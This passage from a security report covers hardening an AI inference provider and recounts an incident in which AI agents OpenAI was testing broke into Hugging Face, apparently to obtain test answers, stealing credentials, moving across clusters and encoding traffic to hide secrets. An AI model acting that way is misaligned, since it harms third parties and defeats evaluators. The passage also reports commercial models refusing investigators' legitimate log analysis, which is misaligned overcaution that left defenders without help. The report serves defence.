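Engineers have to ask for an exception whenever a new feature needs to reach an outside address, and recomputing answers uses accelerators that could serve customers. To test the defences, an engineer can try to send 1 GB of random data out of an inference server by every route they can think of. A scanner outside the network tries every port on the provider's addresses once a day.

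### Isolation of the inference engine

Any program that opens customers' images, videos or datasets runs in a separate process with no credentials or network connection, to contain flaws like the one in vLLM's video decoding. The engine runs without administrative rights, and the credential it uses to load the weights expires once they are in memory.

If an intruder takes over the engine, only the network limits stop them from copying the weights out. Tenants who want protection from the provider's own staff can pay for confidential computing with remote attestation.

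Separate processes add some delay and use more memory. The provider can test the isolation by replacing the decoder with a harmless program that lists every file, address and credential it can reach. If the isolation works, the list should be almost empty.

### Tenant separation

The gateway assigns each tenant its own cache salt, based on the logged-in account, which prevents the timing leak found in the 2024 audit. Resellers have to send a further identifier for each customer. The gateway also limits how much engine time one tenant can use, to prevent slowdowns like the one in the vLLM experiment.

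Tenants lose the speed they would have gained from sharing cached text. Some hospitals may want a server to themselves, which is much more expensive. If that server is busy only a tenth of the time, each answer costs about ten times as much as on a server that is always busy.

An operator can use two test accounts to repeat the 2024 timing audit after every engine upgrade. The operator should also use one account to try to open the other's conversations and adapters by changing the ID numbers in its requests.

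### Stored data and credentials

The provider deletes prompts and answers as soon as it has replied, unless the tenant asks it to keep them. Its logs record only the account, time and token count. It encrypts files and adapters with a different key for each tenant. It issues API keys that expire and have spending caps.

Customers' jobs never receive the keys that customers have stored for other services. A job sends its requests to a small program called a broker, which adds the key and contacts the outside service. An intruder inside the job could misuse the broker until stopped, but could not steal the keys as the intruder at Fireworks did.

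With fewer records, engineers take longer to find the cause of a fault. The broker also becomes an attractive target because it can use every customer's keys. The provider should therefore run a separate broker for each group of tenants.

The provider can test this layer by sending prompts that contain a unique fake password and searching every database, log and backup for it a week later. A copy in an unexpected place means a store is missing from the list.

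### Suppliers

Each supplier gets a separate storage area that contains only the data for its current job, and the provider limits how many records the supplier can read each day. The company that hosts the provider's machines is also a supplier, as Fireworks' second intrusion showed, and its contract needs the same terms on notice and access as any other supplier's.

Every contract requires the supplier to report a suspected intrusion within 24 hours, even if it does not yet know which customers are affected. A day can be too long, as it was for Uber, so the contract also requires the supplier to suspend its own access to the provider's storage immediately.

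These measures limit how much an intruder can take through a supplier, but they cannot protect data the supplier needs to read. Some suppliers will refuse the terms or charge more for them. The provider can test its readiness by cutting off one supplier for an hour at an agreed time, then checking which services stop working and whether any of the supplier's old keys still grant access.

### Detection and recovery: the Hugging Face intrusion

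In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing website, apparently to find the answers to the test. They worked unusually fast for intruders.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) describes how a malicious dataset ran code on a machine that processes uploads. Over a weekend, the attacking agents then collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters of machines. They reached some internal datasets and several service credentials. When it published the disclosure, Hugging Face was still checking whether they had also reached customers' data.

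According to a later summary by the company, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, which seemed to contain hacking challenges and their solutions. The agents also read some records of search queries. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the consultancy noze's summary of the full report, adds that the agents had gained permission to change source code, but a review found no unauthorised changes. Network records ruled out a bulk copy of one internal database. Without them, the company would have had to assume that the database had been copied.

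The agents were active from 9 to 13 July, and Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of their actions. Several monitoring tools raised alerts during the attack, but according to noze, the alerts were given too low a priority and nobody connected them at the time. Hugging Face eventually noticed the intrusion when several related signals appeared together in a system that uses language models to sort security alerts.

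Fortune (2026) reports that most of the agents' actions failed. Failed attempts can reveal an intruder, because a normal program rarely receives hundreds of refusals. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends watching for machine accounts that behave like "a very fast, very tireless human". The invented provider can raise an alert for either pattern.

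On Saturday 11 July at 22:43 UTC, the agents used a stolen credential that gave them administrator rights on several clusters. Their last recorded action was more than 39 hours later, after the security team had cut off their network access. If an alert about the first unusual use of that credential had woken somebody up, the team might have saved most of those hours. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes, any day of the week.

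To remove the intruder, Hugging Face closed the flaws in its dataset processing, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and set stricter rules for what may run on its clusters. It also began replacing other secrets as a precaution. SANS, a security training organisation, reports that the company rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure and had contained the intrusion before OpenAI got in touch.

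Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct the attack from its logs in hours instead of days. Safeguards on commercial models blocked the company's requests because they could not distinguish an investigator studying malicious commands from an attacker writing them. The company instead ran an open model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving its systems.

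The agents had disguised their traffic, so a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets in it. The investigators could read the rest once they had worked out the encoding. If Hugging Face had replaced only the credentials found by the simple search, many others could have remained usable.

The invented provider therefore copies its logs to a separate system, has two people on call at all times and keeps an open model ready for investigations. On-call staff and recovery are both expensive. Replacing 500 credentials by hand, at 15 minutes each, takes 125 hours, so the provider should automate as much of this work as it can.

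A realistic test would start on a Saturday night without warning. A tester would use a planted credential, and the provider would measure how long it takes to respond, cut off access and replace every credential the tester could have read.

### Why the layers must fail separately

The credential the agents used that Saturday belonged to a connector, a program that links internal systems. A setup error had given the credential full administrator rights on several clusters, so dividing the machines into clusters did not contain the agents. tl;dr sec reports that they gained control of all of those clusters in one second.

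A simple calculation shows how much such a credential matters. Suppose an attacker has to get through three layers, each of which fails one time in ten. If they fail independently, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of attacks get through. Now suppose one administrator credential opens all three layers, and attackers steal it in 2% of attacks. The share that get through is

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 = 2.1%.

The shared credential makes a successful attack about 21 times as likely. The table compares some ways to respond.

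| Arrangement | Attacks that get through |
|---|---|
| One credential opens all three layers | 2.1% |
| The provider adds a fourth layer, which the same credential opens | 2.0% |
| The provider halves the risk of theft to 1% | 1.1% |
| The credential opens only two of the three layers | 0.3% |
| Each layer has its own credential, and attackers steal each one independently in 2% of attacks | 0.16% |

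A fourth layer of defence adds almost no protection if the credential that opens the other three also opens it. Preventing that credential from opening one of the layers helps far more than guarding the credential twice as well.

The percentages are invented, and real attackers can try more than once. An intruder who must get through all three layers in a single attempt, starting again after each failure, would need 1,000 attempts on average. If they can keep each foothold while working on the next layer, they need about ten attempts per layer, or 30 in total. AI agents can make 30 attempts very quickly, so detection has to remove intruders from the first layer before they reach the third.

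To find dangerous credentials, the provider can list every credential alongside the layers it opens. Any that open more than one need splitting, starting with these:

| Powers to keep apart | What one stolen credential could do if it had both |
|---|---|
| Granting access to the weights and changing the limits on outgoing data | Copy the weights and send them out |
| Changing source code and signing a release | Put malicious code on every server |
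| Running the servers and deleting logs | Hide the intrusion |
| Reading encrypted tenant data and releasing its keys | Decrypt every tenant's files |
| Administering one cluster and administering another | Take over both at once |
| Managing everyday logins and managing backups | Lock out the staff and destroy the means of recovery |

Separate credentials help little if one person keeps them all on the same laptop, or if one login system can reset them all. The provider should give the credentials to different people and use a second, independent login system for the logs, backups and outgoing-data limits. It also needs an emergency account for each system in case the normal logins stop working. A security key sealed in a safe is a good way to secure such an account, provided somebody regularly checks that the key still works and that nobody has used it.

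Layers that run the same software can share its flaws. If the gateway and the device that limits outgoing data run the same program, one flaw may let an attacker past both. Using different products reduces this risk but gives staff more software to learn and patch.

### Which layers to build first

Few companies can build all eight layers at once. A small host of open models and a frontier developer should start in different places.

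| Order | Small host of open models | Frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Network: close everything except the API | Staff access to the weights |
| 2 | Stored data and credentials | Network and outgoing data |
| 3 | Staff identity and access | Build and release |
| 4 | Inference engine: fast patches, separate decoding | Detection and recovery |
| 5 | Suppliers | Isolation of the inference engine |
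| 6 | Tenant separation | Stored data and credentials |
| 7 | Detection and recovery | Suppliers |
| 8 | Build and release | Tenant separation |

The small host serves weights that anyone can download, so it gains little from limiting outgoing data. It is more likely to lose customers' text and keys to thieves who scan the internet for easy targets. Closing unused ports and deleting old records can take a few days and prevent much of this. The host cannot staff a night shift, so it does better to store little worth stealing, pay another company to watch its alerts and keep a tested way to shut the service down.

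The frontier developer faces a greater threat from patient, well-funded attackers and cannot recall stolen weights, so it should begin with the layers that make the weights hard to reach and slow to copy. It should also start early on the buildings and chips for SL5, which take years to prepare. Detection is a higher priority than it is for the small host because the developer has to assume that a state will eventually get past some of the other layers.

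Tenant separation ranks sixth and last for the frontier developer, mainly because commercial providers already say they separate their caches. This ranking would not justify neglecting customers' data, because the developer has enough staff to work on several layers at once. The clinic would rank the layers differently, because stolen weights would not harm it but a leaked letter could harm its patients.

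### Official guidance and legal duties

Governments have published advice on securing AI systems, but much of it is unfinished or addresses other kinds of organisation.

The American National Security Agency (NSA) led the work on an information sheet called *Deploying AI Systems Securely*. CISA's *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) lists the FBI and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom among the partners. The sheet covers AI systems developed by somebody else, so it suits a small host better than a frontier developer that runs its own model. Its aims include keeping those systems available as well as confidential. NSA (2024) addresses it more narrowly, to operators of national security systems and to defence companies. In April, NSA (2026) announced that it had co-signed newer guidance on AI agents.

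NIST, the American standards agency, is developing "control overlays", which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular uses of AI. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists five planned use cases, including language-model assistants and security controls for developers. The project got its present name in October 2026, after an executive order required American agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

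The overlays are far from complete. NIST aimed to publish the first public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025, but after that year ended, the latest document on the project page was still an outline from January. NIST (2026) describes this outline as covering predictive AI, so it does not directly address a hosted language model. For developers, NIST (2025) suggested linking the catalogue to existing advice on secure development, if resources allowed. In the meantime, the invented provider can use the general catalogue, but it has to decide for itself how to apply it to an inference engine or a KV cache.

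NIST's other project adapts its widely used Cybersecurity Framework to AI. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft, covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. Hugging Face's experience partly concerns using AI for defence, since AI helped it find the intruder but commercial models refused to analyse the evidence. The draft has separate parts on governing, identifying, protecting, detecting, responding and recovering. Most of the eight layers concern protection, so a company that used the draft as a checklist might notice that it had neglected the other five parts.

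NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* listed the project's status as "Reviewing Comments" in mid-November 2026. The profile is not binding, but Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* argues that regulators and plaintiffs could come to use it as a benchmark for reasonable security.

NIST also plans to adapt its advice on incidents and logging. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants in a NIST workshop warned that automated attacks may develop faster than people can respond. NIST, the NSA and CISA have already issued ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

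The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. These providers can use the security part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply. Signing the code is voluntary, but providers that do not sign must show compliance in another way.

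Signatories to the code are asked to state which attackers, including insiders, their security should stop, much as in RAND's levels. Both the code and RAND's levels mainly address theft or unauthorised release of the model. A small host running someone else's open model would not normally count as that model's provider, so this duty would not apply to it.

Customers' data comes under other laws. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires any company that handles personal data, including both frontier developers and small hosts, to protect it appropriately. If the clinic were in the EU and its provider lost patients' letters, the provider would have to tell the clinic without undue delay. The clinic would then normally have to inform the regulator within 72 hours, unless the loss was unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk.

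None of this tells customers whether they are getting the model they pay for. Zhou and colleagues compared seven groups of frameworks and regulations with their six security goals, and found that none covered what they call service integrity from the customer's side. For every request x, service integrity requires that

D(S(x), M*(x)) ≤ ε and c(S, x) = π(τ(x)).

The first part means that the answers of the actual service, S, may differ from those of the promised model, M*, by at most a small amount, ε. The second means that the charge, c, must match the published price, π, for the number of tokens processed, τ.

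The eight layers do not guarantee this either, because they protect the provider and its tenants from thieves and intruders, but here the provider itself may be cheating. The provider could let an outside auditor send prompts from an ordinary account, compare the answers with those of a reference copy and recount the tokens. The reference copy would have to stay on the provider's isolated machines, since giving the auditor the weights would create another copy that could be stolen. The auditor would then need attestation, or some other proof, that the reference machine was running the promised model.
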